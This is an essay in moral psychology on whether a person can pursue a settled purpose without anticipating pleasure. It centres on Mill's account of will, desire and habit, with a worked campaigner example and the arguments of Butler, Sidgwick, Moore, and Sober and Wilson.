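# Whether a fixed purpose can be pursued without anticipating pleasure: will, desire and settled goals

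## The question and the distinctions it needs

The British utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) believed that people desire nothing for its own sake except pleasure and freedom from pain. This is a form of psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and the avoidance of pain ultimately move people to act. Mill grew up with the idea, which his father James Mill and the reformer Jeremy Bentham both more or less took for granted.

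In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill considers an objection to his account of desire. The objector grants that desire may always aim at pleasure, but argues that will is different from desire. On this view, a person of "confirmed virtue", or anyone else with fixed purposes, carries them out without thinking of the pleasure of contemplating them or the pleasure that success might bring. Such a person persists even when those pleasures have diminished, through a change of character or a dulling of feeling, or when the pains of the pursuit outweigh them. A fixed purpose here is a standing commitment to an end or a course of conduct that continues to guide action without a fresh decision each time. Mill replies, "All this I fully admit", and adds that he has said the same elsewhere.

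### What the objection threatens

Utilitarianism judges conduct by its effect on everyone's happiness, and Mill took happiness to be pleasure and the absence of pain. He thought such a first principle could not be proved in the ordinary sense, so he offered evidence instead. He argued that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. People desire their own happiness, so happiness is a good. To show that it is the only good, he also had to show that people "never desire anything else", but they seem to desire virtue, money and fame too. Mill replied that these begin as means to happiness and become parts of it by association. The miser who once wanted money for what it buys now finds happiness in having it.

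Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, traces the weight Mill gives desire to his empiricism. On this reading, ultimate ends are the axioms of practical reasoning, only experience can support an axiom, and desire is part of experience because a person feels it. A fixed purpose is hard to fit into this account because Mill calls will "the active phenomenon", the side of the mind that issues in action, and contrasts it with desire, which is a passive feeling. Yet from a premise about what people desire he concludes that happiness is "the sole end of human action". If some people act steadily for an end they no longer desire, his argument has a gap between desire and action. Mill tried to close the gap by arguing that desire first creates the will, which habit then controls.

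In his proof, Mill argues from psychological hedonism, which is about what moves people, to ethical hedonism, which is about what has value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines ethical hedonism as the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. Either doctrine could be true without the other. For example, pleasure could be the only thing that matters even if people foolishly pursue many other things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes a strong form of psychological hedonism, on which only the wish for pleasure moves people, from a weak form, on which that wish often or always has some influence on behaviour. Hardly anybody disputes the weak form, but it would not support Mill's proof.

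The proof also needs a distinction between ends and means. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and a means only for what it leads to. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) calls a desire instrumental if the person has it only because they believe that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire, and ultimate otherwise. An instrumental desire therefore disappears when that belief does. Someone who wants money only for what it buys would lose interest in it on a desert island, but Mill's miser would not. "Terminal goal" is a wider term than "ultimate desire" because an agent may either desire a terminal goal, in Mill's sense of finding the idea of it pleasant, or only will it.

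### Three ties between pleasure and a purpose

Pleasure can be the target of a purpose, a feeling we have now when we think of it, or its cause. Much of the confusion about hedonism comes from confusing these three roles. The American moral philosopher Richard Brandt distinguished them in an encyclopedia article, *Hedonism* (1967), and the distinctions here closely follow his.

When pleasure is the goal, a person chooses one action over another because they believe, perhaps without putting it into words, that it will be more pleasant, or less unpleasant, for them. This is what most people understand by hedonism, but some cases are hard for it to explain. Brandt observes that politicians care how history books will treat them after they are dead, though they can hardly expect to get any pleasure from it then. *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941), by the psychologist Karl Duncker, describes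 an atheist who shoots a dictator to save the nation, certain of dying for it and expecting no reward after death.

The assassin may still find the thought of a free country attractive. The pleasure is in having the thought, and it tips the choice whether or not any enjoyment will follow. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), John Skorupski writes that generous people take pleasure in the prospect of giving, which is not the prospect of getting pleasure. The pleasure is the giver's own, but it does not follow that the giver is aiming at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts that Mill warned against that inference in his notes on his father's psychology.

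The philosopher Peter Carruthers currently defends the tie through present thought. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he holds that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in. When a person imagines an option, evaluative systems in the brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of how the option appears. Carruthers treats goals as a different kind of mental state from these desires. In *Human Motives* (2023), he argues that pleasure represents its object as good, which allows people to have motives other than seeking pleasure, including real altruism and duty.

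Pleasure may also be the cause of a purpose. A person values ice cream because they have enjoyed it, and perhaps values courage because their parents praised it. This cause does not limit what the person now values. Pleasure might only have *formed* the purpose, or it might also be needed to *maintain* it. In the first case the purpose could continue after the pleasure stops, while in the second it should fade.

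Brandt points out that only the target version could support a proof like Mill's. If people want only pleasure, and what people want for itself is what is desirable, then only pleasure is desirable. This doesn't follow if people merely find the thought of their goals pleasant, because the goals could then be anything. That is awkward for Mill, who says it is impossible to desire a thing "except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant", which sounds much more like a claim about the pleasantness of a present thought than about the target of desire. The distinction may also explain why reference works disagree about him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mill among the motivational hedonists, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mill denies that he accepted the doctrine in the form Bentham sometimes gave it. Both can be right if they refer to different links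 between pleasure and desire.

Garson draws a similar distinction between two kinds of hedonism. Inferential hedonism treats pleasure as the target of desire. It holds that people's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and freedom from pain, and that every other desire rests on a belief that satisfying it will cause pleasure or will itself amount to pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism treats pleasure as a cause that maintains desires. It allows ultimate desires to be for anything, but holds that they last only because they are associated with pleasure. On this view, a person can genuinely desire a stranger's welfare for its own sake, but the desire would soon fade if it lost that association.

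Garson allows that pleasant thoughts can help maintain a desire. A monk may have a lifelong desire for sex that he never satisfies, and the reinforcement hedonist explains its persistence by the pleasure he gets from imagining sex. This is the same pleasure that figures in the tie through present thought, but here it helps the desire persist into the future. Both of Garson's doctrines concern desires, so as worded they don't cover a purpose that someone wills without desiring. A reinforcement hedonist would presumably want to say that such a purpose must also fade without reinforcement.

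A person can therefore enjoy contemplating a purpose without expecting pleasure from fulfilling it, or the reverse. Someone may long for revenge and enjoy picturing it while knowing that the act itself would give them no pleasure. Someone else may hate the thought of a cold swim but go because they always feel wonderful afterwards. Mill's objector mentions both kinds of pleasure, and Mill concedes that a fixed purpose can be pursued without either. He maintains only that pleasure formed the purpose.

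### The campaigner

An example with invented numbers helps show what each kind of hedonist has to say. Suppose a campaigner is trying to get a polluted river cleaned up. At the start she expects 10 units of pleasure from the work and 3 of pain, a balance of +7, compared with 0 for giving up. Years later her friends have left and the meetings are dreary. She now expects 2 units of pleasure and 6 of pain, a balance of −4, but she carries on.

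A simple hedonist who counts only those anticipated pleasures and pains correctly predicts what she does in the early years, because 7 is more than 0. The same hedonist also predicts, wrongly, that she will stop when the balance falls below zero. (This arithmetic assumes that pleasure and pain can be put on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it has some problems.) The hedonist has three possible replies.

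One explanation is guilt, since the figures may leave out how bad she would feel if she gave up. If she expects more than 4 units of guilt, carrying on at −4 is still better for her. Brandt holds that for this explanation to work, she must believe, at least vaguely, that quitting would leave her less happy, and must be going on only because she believes it. Finding the idea of quitting repugnant is not enough, since that is a fact about her present thought. A fair test would lower the guilt she expects and leave the river as it is. Suppose she learns, on good evidence, that people who leave such campaigns feel bad for a week and then recover, so she now expects only 1 unit of guilt. Quitting is then −1 and carrying on is −4, so if guilt was what kept her going, we would expect her to quit. Finding her an able successor would be a poor test, because it would help the river as well as relieve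 her guilt.

The hedonist can instead leave the −4 unchanged and ask how she feels when she decides. The thought of another year's work might be worth +1 to her and the thought of walking away −2, even though the year itself will be grim. To test this, someone would have to measure the feeling separately from the choice over many days, including days when illness or exhaustion flattens it. If she still turns up when the thought of quitting is more pleasant, the explanation fails. People often use the attractiveness of a thought as their test of what somebody prefers, but a hedonist who infers the pleasant thought from the choice protects the theory from counterexamples only by removing its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same complaint about hedonist retellings in general, that a theory able to absorb every apparent counterexample may not be testable.

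Appealing to habit is the last resort, and it requires the largest concession. On this account, the good years trained her to continue, and she now does so without feeling or expecting pleasure. To test whether she is following a routine or pursuing an end, suppose she moved to another town, away from the weekly meeting and the familiar faces. If she dropped the river campaign, habit in the ordinary sense would explain her behaviour well enough. If she found new allies and a new line of attack, it would be an odd sort of habit, since it would involve planning. The passage of time would help to distinguish the two causal versions. If pleasure has to maintain a purpose, hers should weaken over a long period at −4 with no pleasant imagining to compensate. If pleasure was needed only to form the purpose, it need not weaken. A campaigner who had never found her cause pleasant, even in thought,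 would be a problem for both versions.

If the habit explanation is right, pleasure does not move her today. Psychological hedonism is then false of her, unless "ultimately" in its definition means only "originally".

### A question of fact

Mill called it "a question of fact and experience" whether people desire anything for itself other than what is pleasant to them. He thought the way to settle it was "practised self-consciousness and self-observation, assisted by observation of others". On Feldblyum's reading, a person must also consider whether a feeling or judgement has some other source that would undermine it, and accept only provisionally whatever passes this test. The campaigner could ask herself in this way whether she cares about the river or about avoiding the feeling of being a deserter.

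Her answer would be evidence about what she has in mind when she decides, but much weaker evidence about what formed the purpose twenty years ago or what keeps it going. Arguments can narrow the options to those that make sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even designing a study to separate basic motives from derived ones would be a serious challenge. Choice studies bear on the target version because they can show people choosing what they do not expect to enjoy. Learning experiments bear on habit: researchers spoil a reward after training and watch whether the trained action continues. Brain experiments can test whether the pull towards a thing ever separates from the pleasure of it. Garson thinks that decisively refuting inferential hedonism would take a human being who wants something while anticipating no pleasure from it at all, and in 2016 knew of no well-documented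 case. Reinforcement hedonism would face a problem if pleasure and the strengthening of desire turned out to be separate effects of a common cause. Artificial agents trained by reward offer a comparison outside biology, since their reward is a number that changes behaviour and that the agent need not feel or represent.

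## Mill's answer: the will starts in desire and is kept up by habit

When Mill admitted that people can act without thinking of pleasure, he gave up part of what his father had taught him. James Mill explained motives in *Pleasurable or Painful States, Contemplated as Consequents of Our Own Acts*, a section of his psychology treatise, *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*. On his account, a person has a motive only when they connect the idea of a pleasure with the idea of an action of their own that would cause it. He counted relief from pain as a pleasure. A person who has made this connection will tend to act, unless a stronger motive stops them.

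James Mill's example is a man tempted to commit adultery with his friend's wife. The man associates the act with pleasure, but also with the pain of the husband and wife, the indignation of other people and his own later self-reproach. He acts on whichever associations are stronger. Habit matters because repetition can make the link with the pleasure too strong, while lack of practice leaves the link with the pains too weak. Mill thought that a good education would make the strength of each association match the real value of the pleasure or pain. Elsewhere he summarized the theory: "A motive, then, is the idea of a pleasure."

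In this theory, habit makes some ideas of pleasure more powerful than others but never replaces pleasure, so the campaigner who carries on at a balance of −4 must have some further pleasure or relief in mind. The younger Mill, who became critical of his father's psychology after a depression that began in 1826, came to think that habit could do more.

### From means to end to habit

Mill explains the change in a chapter on free will in *A System of Logic* (1843). He believed that anyone who knew a person's character and motives completely could predict what the person would do. But he wrote that a motive is not always "the anticipation of a pleasure or of a pain". A person may begin by doing something for pleasure. Through association they come to want the action without thinking of what it leads to, and through habit they keep willing it whether or not it is pleasant.

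Mill relied on the law of association, which holds that when someone has often experienced two things together, thinking of one tends to make them think of the other. In *Utilitarianism*, he uses it to explain the miser. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but people constantly connect it with the things it buys. The desire to have money can then become stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing as the desires that money was supposed to serve fade. People come to desire power and fame for themselves in much the same way, though Mill thinks these also seem to give some pleasure from the start. People first value virtue because it brings pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain, but some come to love it for itself.

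Through association, the miser comes to want money for its own sake, and the lover of virtue comes to want virtue in the same way, but their desires still depend on pleasure and pain. The miser is unhappy if he fails to get money. If being virtuous gave the lover of virtue no pleasure and falling short gave him no pain, he would stop desiring virtue, except perhaps for its other benefits to himself or to people he cared about.

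Habit breaks the connection. Mill considers the reply that the action has itself become pleasant, so the person is still acting for pleasure. He accepts that association has this effect, but says that "the matter does not end here". Some people keep up a harmful excess long after they have stopped enjoying it. The "moral hero" perseveres even though the satisfaction of doing right does not nearly make up for what he suffers and gives up. Mill's term for a habit of willing is "purpose". In his view, people have a confirmed character only when their purposes no longer depend on the pleasures and pains that first gave rise to them.

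### Three kinds of habit

In *Utilitarianism* Mill treats this as an instance of the familiar power of habit, and he distinguishes three cases. Sometimes people act unconsciously and notice only afterwards, like someone who has moved house and finds himself walking to his old front door. Sometimes they will an action consciously, but against what they would prefer on reflection. Mill has harmful indulgences in mind, and a drinker who pours another glass while wishing he could stop would be an example. Sometimes a habitual act of will carries out an intention that the person also has at other times. Mill's examples are the person of confirmed virtue and everyone who pursues a definite end deliberately and consistently.

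The absent-minded walker has no end in view, and the drinker is acting against his own. The examples that make habit such a convincing explanation therefore don't show anyone pursuing a fixed purpose, which is what Mill needs to explain.

Mill also doesn't explain what keeps up a person's general intention. The habit he describes is an act of will "in the individual instance", which fulfils a general intention that he mentions separately. Habit may well get the campaigner to this week's meeting when she has no wish to go, but her continuing intention to have the river cleaned still needs explaining. If she still desires a clean river, then on Mill's view pleasure still lies behind everything she does for it, and he has conceded less than he seems to. If the intention is itself a habit, it is unlike the drinker's, because it lets her drop a failed petition and try a lawsuit.

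The *Logic* makes the difficulty worse. Mill says there that people feel morally free when they feel they are masters of their habits and temptations, and that only a person of confirmed virtue is completely free. He must then hold that such a person acts from habit and also controls their habits. Perhaps he means that one good habit keeps the others in order. But a habit that someone could examine and give up, if they saw reason to, sounds more like a commitment.

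### Why the will needs desire to begin

"Will is the child of desire", Mill writes, and it stops depending on desire only when habit takes over. To support this, he turns from the moral hero to someone whose will to do right is still weak. He thinks the only way to strengthen it is to make the person desire virtue, by getting them to see it as pleasant or its absence as painful. A parent might praise a child for owning up to something, which creates a new association between honesty and pleasure. Or the parent might point out how much better the child feels now, which draws attention to a pleasure that honesty already brings. With enough practice, the child will tell the truth without thinking about either pleasure.

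This is almost exactly James Mill's theory of education. His son John Stuart Mill still uses it to explain how people acquire a good character, but no longer to explain how they act once they have one.

Mill's argument is not strong as it stands. He says that pleasure and pain are the only way to produce a good will, but he doesn't consider any others. Suppose someone reads about factory farming, concludes that eating meat is wrong, and gives it up with regret. Mill would have to say that the thought of eating meat had become painful. Perhaps it had, but he would also have to show that the pain produced the resolution and did not just accompany it.

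Mill had been more cautious in the *Logic*, where he declined to say whether all voluntary actions begin as means to pleasure. He also wrote that the wish to change one's own character comes either from painful experience of the character one already has or from "some strong feeling of admiration or aspiration accidentally aroused". Admiration is often pleasant, but people can admire someone's courage without expecting to enjoy being brave.

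Although Mill is a hedonist, he wants people's wills to become independent of pleasure because this makes their conduct more reliable. Pleasant and painful associations don't keep people steady enough, and being able to rely on a person's conduct matters a great deal to others and also to that person. So Mill recommends the habit of virtue for its consequences.

### What is left when the pleasure has gone

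When Mill makes his concession, he mentions an earlier statement, presumably the one in the *Logic*. But the two books differ on whether desire survives the loss of pleasure. In the *Logic*, when people no longer find any pleasure in an action, "we still continue to desire the action, and consequently to do it". In the later *Utilitarianism*, the desire may disappear and leave only the will, since "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself".

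Mill claims in *Utilitarianism* that desire is always in proportion to the pleasantness of the idea. The moral hero of the *Logic* seems to be an exception. If Mill had repeated the sentence from the *Logic* in his proof, he would have given his opponents a counterexample.

The two passages can be partly reconciled. In the *Logic* Mill says that the hero gets no pleasure from the action and perhaps expects none to follow from it. This leaves open that the hero takes pleasure in the *thought* of it, which would be enough for desire by the rule in *Utilitarianism*. But the objector in *Utilitarianism* says that this pleasure may also be "much diminished", and Mill agrees. By his own rule the desire must then be much weaker too, so he needs something else to explain why the person is as determined as ever.

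Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to *Utilitarianism*, notes that Mill's view of will and desire changed during his life and that his argument in *Utilitarianism* requires him to separate them. That requirement is a reason to be suspicious of the change, especially since Mill describes much the same steadfast person in both books and mentions no new observation to explain why he now calls the person's motivation "will" when he once called it "desire".

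Mill also says in *Utilitarianism*, though not in the *Logic*, that people with a habitual purpose often desire the thing only *because* they will it. If they desire it, the idea of it must be pleasant to some degree, so the purpose must have made it pleasant. Someone who has resolved to walk a long coastal path may come to love the thought of a dull final mile because it will complete the walk. An observer who concluded that this pleasure kept her walking would have cause and effect the wrong way round.

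Mill is also inconsistent about whether a purpose counts as a motive. Dale Miller, in *Internal Sanctions in Mill's Moral Psychology* (1998), points out that the *Logic* strongly implies that it does, whereas in *Utilitarianism* Mill contrasts acting from a motive with acting from habit. Miller finds the same inconsistency within Mill's book on the philosopher William Hamilton. It may just be the result of careless drafting or of arguing against believers in free will. But Miller also suggests that Mill sometimes reserved "motive" for things people weigh when they deliberate, such as desires and aversions. That would exclude habits, which settle the matter before deliberation starts.

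Mill returned to his father's definition of a motive in 1869, in a note to a new edition of the *Analysis*. He accepted that a motive to do something consists in associating pleasure with doing it, but he put off discussing the will. If every action needs a motive and every motive is an idea of pleasure, nobody can have the kind of fixed purpose that Mill describes. But if purposes also count as motives, people can act without aiming at pleasure, and psychological hedonism is false.

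### Was Mill still a hedonist?

Skorupski thinks that Mill did count purposes as motives. According to his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill held that every action has a motive but that likings and aversions are only one kind. People can therefore act conscientiously, out of a settled purpose, when they have no inclination to do so. This makes Mill's view of action closer to Immanuel Kant's than to that of David Hume, who thought that every action ultimately comes from a desire. Unlike Kant, though, Mill did not think that a virtuous will was good in itself. Skorupski adds that Mill never explains what it would be for reason to inform a purpose. This is a serious gap, because an answer might have helped distinguish a person of principle from someone who merely acts out of habit.

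Nicholas Sturgeon, in *Mill's Hedonism* (2010), defends Mill against the charge that he contradicts himself by saying that happiness is just pleasure and the absence of pain, but that money and virtue can be *part* of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed the suggestion that a miser's coins could be part of his feelings. Sturgeon answers that to desire something as part of your happiness is to desire it for the immediate pleasure of having it. The miser enjoys owning money, while other people enjoy what they can buy with it, so strictly speaking they all want pleasure.

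Sturgeon finds support for this in Mill's essay on the philosopher William Whewell, where Mill writes that other people's good "becomes our pleasure because we have learnt to find pleasure in it". Critics reply that on this account virtue is only another means to pleasure, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called Mill's talk of "parts" loose phrasing. Sturgeon replies that a woman who is delighted by her friend's recovery, with no thought of what she will gain from it, has an unselfish pleasure even if her desire is for that pleasure. But he doesn't share Mill's psychology. He believes that people want many things for their own sake in the strictest sense, and that the pleasure usually comes from getting what they wanted.

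Even on this very hedonistic reading, the will is an exception. Sturgeon notes that for Mill a person acting from habit need not be aiming at their own happiness, so someone with a settled will to help others could do so without desiring the good of others at all. Crisp applies the same idea to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If people desire only their own pleasure, it is hard to see which desire could lead him to do it, so Mill has to say that he acts from a will formed by habit. This explanation is strained, because the soldier cannot have formed a habit of falling on grenades. The habit would have to be much more general, such as putting his comrades first, and he would need judgement to see what that required in a situation he had never met.

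David Brink denies that Mill was a hedonist. In *Mill's Deliberative Utilitarianism*, Brink (1992) argues that happiness for Mill consists mainly in exercising one's rational capacities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supports this with Mill's claim that experienced judges prefer intellectual activities out of a "sense of dignity". On his reading, the judges enjoy these activities because they see their value, whereas a hedonist would say that the activities are valuable because people enjoy them. If this were Mill's view, fixed purposes would be much less puzzling, because a person can still see a thing's value on days when they don't enjoy it.

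In his review of Brink's 2013 book *Mill's Progressive Principles*, Skorupski replies that Mill used pleasure to measure how desirable a thing is, but not necessarily how admirable it is. The evidence that something is admirable would be that people admire it. A hedonist about happiness can therefore allow for a sense of dignity. The distinction also fits the case of the moral hero, whom we may admire for persevering without thinking that persevering makes him happier.

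Brink's reading rests mostly on other parts of Mill's work, especially *On Liberty* and the discussion of higher pleasures. It is harder to reconcile with the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, which Mill ends by saying that the virtuous will is only a means to good and that nothing is good for human beings unless it is pleasant or a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. But Skorupski, Sturgeon and Crisp, who regard Mill as a hedonist about what is good, agree that he allowed people to act without aiming at pleasure. Crisp concludes that Mill was not a psychological hedonist in the usual sense, since his hedonism was about what people desire and left open what they might do.

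### Does the concession sink the proof?

One premise of Mill's proof is that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness. This premise requires hedonism to be true only of desire, not of will, so someone who wills virtue without desiring it is not a counterexample. Such a person does raise a problem for the other premise, that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it. Mill needs to explain why a feeling counts as evidence when a lifetime of effort does not.

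Mill has to treat conduct as relevant, because he argues that nobody could be convinced that happiness is an end unless people acknowledged it as one "in theory and in practice". The campaigner has spent twenty years trying to get a river cleaned, and it is hard to imagine a clearer way of acknowledging in practice that a clean river is an end.

Mill answers that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". This is reasonable, because the drinker keeps drinking without pleasure and against his own better judgement, and no one would take that as a sign that drink is good in itself. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that what is pursued is intrinsically good. People who believe that virtue is good in itself should agree with Mill about the drinker, so he isn't begging the question against them.

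But Mill needs the stronger claim that a settled will is *never* evidence, and he can't establish it just by pointing to where the will came from. Desires have mechanical origins too. As Sturgeon observes, the love of virtue and the love of money come from the same blind process of association, and Mill gives no reason to think one more rational than the other. Yet he treats the miser's desire as evidence that money has become part of the miser's happiness. If a mechanical origin doesn't disqualify a desire as evidence, Mill needs to explain why it would disqualify a purpose.

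One possible answer comes from Feldblyum's point that desire is felt and is therefore part of experience. Willing would then be less like seeing that a bridge is open than like telling people it is open out of habit. The comparison is helpful, but Mill's account of inner experience covers more than feelings. In a passage Feldblyum quotes from Mill's book on Hamilton, Mill also includes "the mind's own acts". People can be as directly aware of having resolved to do something as of wanting to do it.

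D. P. Dryer finds a more exact rule in Mill. In his essay *Mill's Utilitarianism*, an introduction to a volume of Mill's collected works, he says that a desire counts as evidence only if the person has experienced that kind of thing and was glad of it on its own account. The gladness is the real evidence and the desire is secondary. This rules out pursuit from mere habit, and the rule wasn't invented for that purpose, since it also rules out the desires of people who have never tried the thing they want. But if only gladness counts, it is hardly surprising that the evidence favours pleasure. The rule excludes from the start the view that honesty is good even when nobody is glad of it.

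The word "desire" raises a similar worry. Mill says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. Millgram, in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2000), takes him literally, so that "people desire only happiness" is true by definition and means only that people desire what they desire. Millgram admits that this is puzzling, because Mill calls it a question of fact. Crisp thinks Mill is making an empirical claim: we can conceive of desiring something that isn't pleasant, but when we examine our experience we find that we never do. Observation can help settle the matter only if Crisp is right, because on Millgram's reading anything a person pursued without pleasure would by definition be willed, not desired, and so couldn't count against Mill.

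Mill's reply about habit succeeds as a defence, because he can admit that people have fixed purposes and consistently believe that only pleasure is good in itself. But if he means it to show that a settled will could never be evidence of any other good, the reply begs the question by assuming that confirmed virtue is nothing more than habit. The campaigner might say that she carries on because she can see that the river matters. Mill can't easily accept this, since he believes that to think of something as desirable for its own sake *is* to think of it as pleasant. He would have to tell her that when the thought of a clean river stopped pleasing her, she stopped believing it was worth having for its own sake, and she may well know that this is false.

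## Arguments about what desire aims at

Mill's answer to the campaigner works only if desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same. If people can desire things they don't find pleasant, she may still want a clean river, and we don't need habit to explain why she carries on. Philosophers had begun arguing about this more than a century before *Utilitarianism*.

### Butler on what comes before pleasure

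In the 1720s it was something of a fashion to profess that everyone acts from self-interest. The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), thought that this rested on a confusion. He separated self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbour. Each of these passions aims at something outside the person, and pleasure comes from getting it. In outline, he argued:

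1. People enjoy getting a thing only if they already have an appetite or affection for it.
2. People enjoy eating, winning honours and helping their friends.
3. So they already have appetites or affections for these things.
4. A desire that must exist before a pleasure is not a desire for that pleasure.
5. So people desire some things other than pleasure.

Butler supports the first premise by remarking that without an appetite for food, we would enjoy eating it no more than swallowing a stone. The conclusion does not imply that disinterested desires are noble, since in his view someone who ruins himself to destroy an enemy is as disinterested as someone who does so to save a friend.

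Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives a modern version of the argument with a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln had just told a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good from selfishness when he saw a sow whose piglets were in danger of drowning. He got out and rescued them. When the passenger asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that rescuing the piglets could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them. Inferring that Lincoln aimed at satisfaction because he got it would be like inferring that an ocean liner crosses the Atlantic in order to burn coal because it burns coal on the way, an example from William James.

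Butler's first premise is too strong. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), agreed with Butler's conclusion but pointed out that many pleasures, especially of sight, hearing and smell, don't seem to depend on any earlier desire. A child can enjoy the smell of cut grass the first time without having wanted it. A hedonist can answer Butler's example of the stone by saying that our bodies are made so that food gives us pleasure and stones don't, which requires no prior desire.

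Even if the first premise were true, the argument would show only that *some* desire comes before the pleasure. That desire could be for something wanted only as a means. Someone who wants a promotion purely for the holidays it will pay for is delighted on the day she gets it. Her delight depends on an earlier desire for the promotion, as Butler would expect, but her ultimate aim may still be pleasure.

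Butler could reply that not every desire can be like this. If every pleasure came from satisfying a desire, and people desired everything else only for the pleasure of getting it, the process could never start. Feinberg imagines a man called Jones who cares nothing for knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and wants only to be happy. Feinberg argues that nothing Jones could get would make him happy, because nothing else matters to him. But this reply again assumes that every pleasure comes from satisfying a desire. Jones can enjoy a hot bath, and then want another for the pleasure of it. Butler's argument is most convincing for pleasures that seem to depend on caring about something, like a fan's joy when her team wins. In those cases it makes hedonism less plausible without refuting it.

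Butler's argument also starts from pleasure, so it is of little use when there isn't any. If a court ruling in favour of the river delights the campaigner, her delight is some evidence that she already cared about the river. But we can't use the argument to infer anything about what she wants if the ruling gives her no pleasure.

### Sidgwick on impulses that come apart

Sidgwick looked for better evidence in his own experience. He reasoned roughly as follows:

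1. If two impulses sometimes lead a person to do different things, they are different impulses.
2. The impulse towards a thing and the desire for the pleasure of it sometimes lead a person to do different things.
3. So the impulse towards a thing is not the desire for the pleasure of it.

He thought that hunger is an impulse to eat. A gourmand also wants the pleasure of eating, and this second desire may lead him to work up an appetite before dinner or to hold back so that the meal lasts longer. Sympathy is similar. People who hear about someone's suffering can often end their own distress most easily by thinking about something else. They sometimes feel an impulse to do so, and can distinguish it from the impulse to help.

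These examples convincingly show that some desires differ from the desire for pleasure, but not that those desires are ultimate. A desire for a promotion also differs from a desire for pleasure, and the two may lead to different actions if a person is slow to notice that the new job would be miserable. To show that a desire is ultimate, Sidgwick needs an example of someone who acts on it without expecting pleasure, because an instrumental desire should disappear once the person stops believing that satisfying it will bring pleasure.

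Sidgwick thought that some people had died for the kind of posthumous fame that Brandt's politicians care about, without expecting to enjoy it. Someone who sacrifices his happiness for truth or freedom may feel that the sacrifice "will not repay him" and still resolve to make it. He closely resembles Mill's person of fixed purpose, but Sidgwick attributes the sacrifice to an impulse towards something other than pleasure, whereas Mill would attribute it to the will.

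If Sidgwick describes these people correctly, they do not always aim at pleasure. Pleasure may still help maintain their purposes, and he himself says that recurring pleasures sustain even the most devoted enthusiast.

A hedonist may answer that people aim at pleasure unconsciously. Sidgwick admits that this is hard to disprove, because getting what one wants usually brings some pleasure, but he thinks it is just as hard to prove. If we ignore what people are conscious of and consider only the movements of their bodies, the survival of the individual or the species seems a more likely aim than pleasure. He also considers the theory that all desires grew by association out of desires for pleasure. He finds no evidence for this, and suggests that children think about pleasure less than adults do. Even if the theory were true, it would explain only how desires began. People can cultivate kindness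 for the pleasure it brings, but once they are kind, they want to do good to others for the others' sake. Mill could say something similar about the will, but not about desire.

Sidgwick also noticed that people may need to forget about pleasure to get it. Someone starting a game usually wants the excitement and has no interest in winning, but he won't get much excitement unless he comes to want to win. A player who thinks constantly about his own enjoyment never enters fully into the contest. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A hedonist can accept it as practical advice, but anyone who follows it successfully ends up desiring something other than pleasure.

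### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

In 1903 G. E. Moore tried to explain why hedonism about desire is so tempting. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, he imagines wanting a glass of port. The idea of drinking it gives him pleasure, and this pleasure helps to produce the desire. Moore thinks that hedonists mistake this present pleasure for the target of the desire. In a phrase he borrows from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, they confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". His argument is this:

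1. A pleasant thought may be among the causes of every desire.
2. The object of a desire is what the thought is about, and not the pleasure that the thought produces.
3. A pleasant thought can be about something other than pleasure, such as port.
4. So even if a pleasant thought helps to cause every desire, it doesn't follow that every desire is for pleasure.

This is valid, but it only blocks an inference. Somebody who wants port may still be thinking about pleasure. Moore therefore adds that pleasure can't be *all* that person wants, because then the desire might just as well lead to drinking wormwood. This is a poor argument, because the hedonist can reply that Moore believes port will taste good and wormwood won't, and that anyone who wants only an end still has to choose a means to it.

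Moore was willing to grant, without vouching for it, that an actual pleasure helps to cause every mental activity. If so, someone who had already decided to do something would still need a pleasant thought to carry it out. But Moore gives no evidence for this idea, and Mill himself would not have claimed as much about fixed purposes.

### What would make a reliable parent?

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson approached the question differently in *Unto Others* (1998), by asking which kind of motive natural selection was likely to produce. Garson presents a simplified version of their argument that concerns only parents. Natural selection has made parents typically care for their children. It could have done this by giving them an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them an ultimate desire for their own pleasure and arranged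 for them to enjoy looking after their children. The argument has five steps:

1. If two mechanisms are equally available and cost the same energy, selection is more likely to produce the more reliable one.
2. Direct concern and concern for one's own feelings were equally available.
3. They cost the same energy.
4. Direct concern makes parents more reliable.
5. So selection is more likely to have produced direct concern.

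Availability depends on whether the right mutations would have occurred in ancestral populations. Sober and Wilson think neither design was more available, because both rely on the same system of beliefs and desires. They also think neither was more energy-efficient, because the designs differ only in what the desires are about. Garson gives the example that representing someone else eating ice cream takes no more effort than representing oneself eating it.

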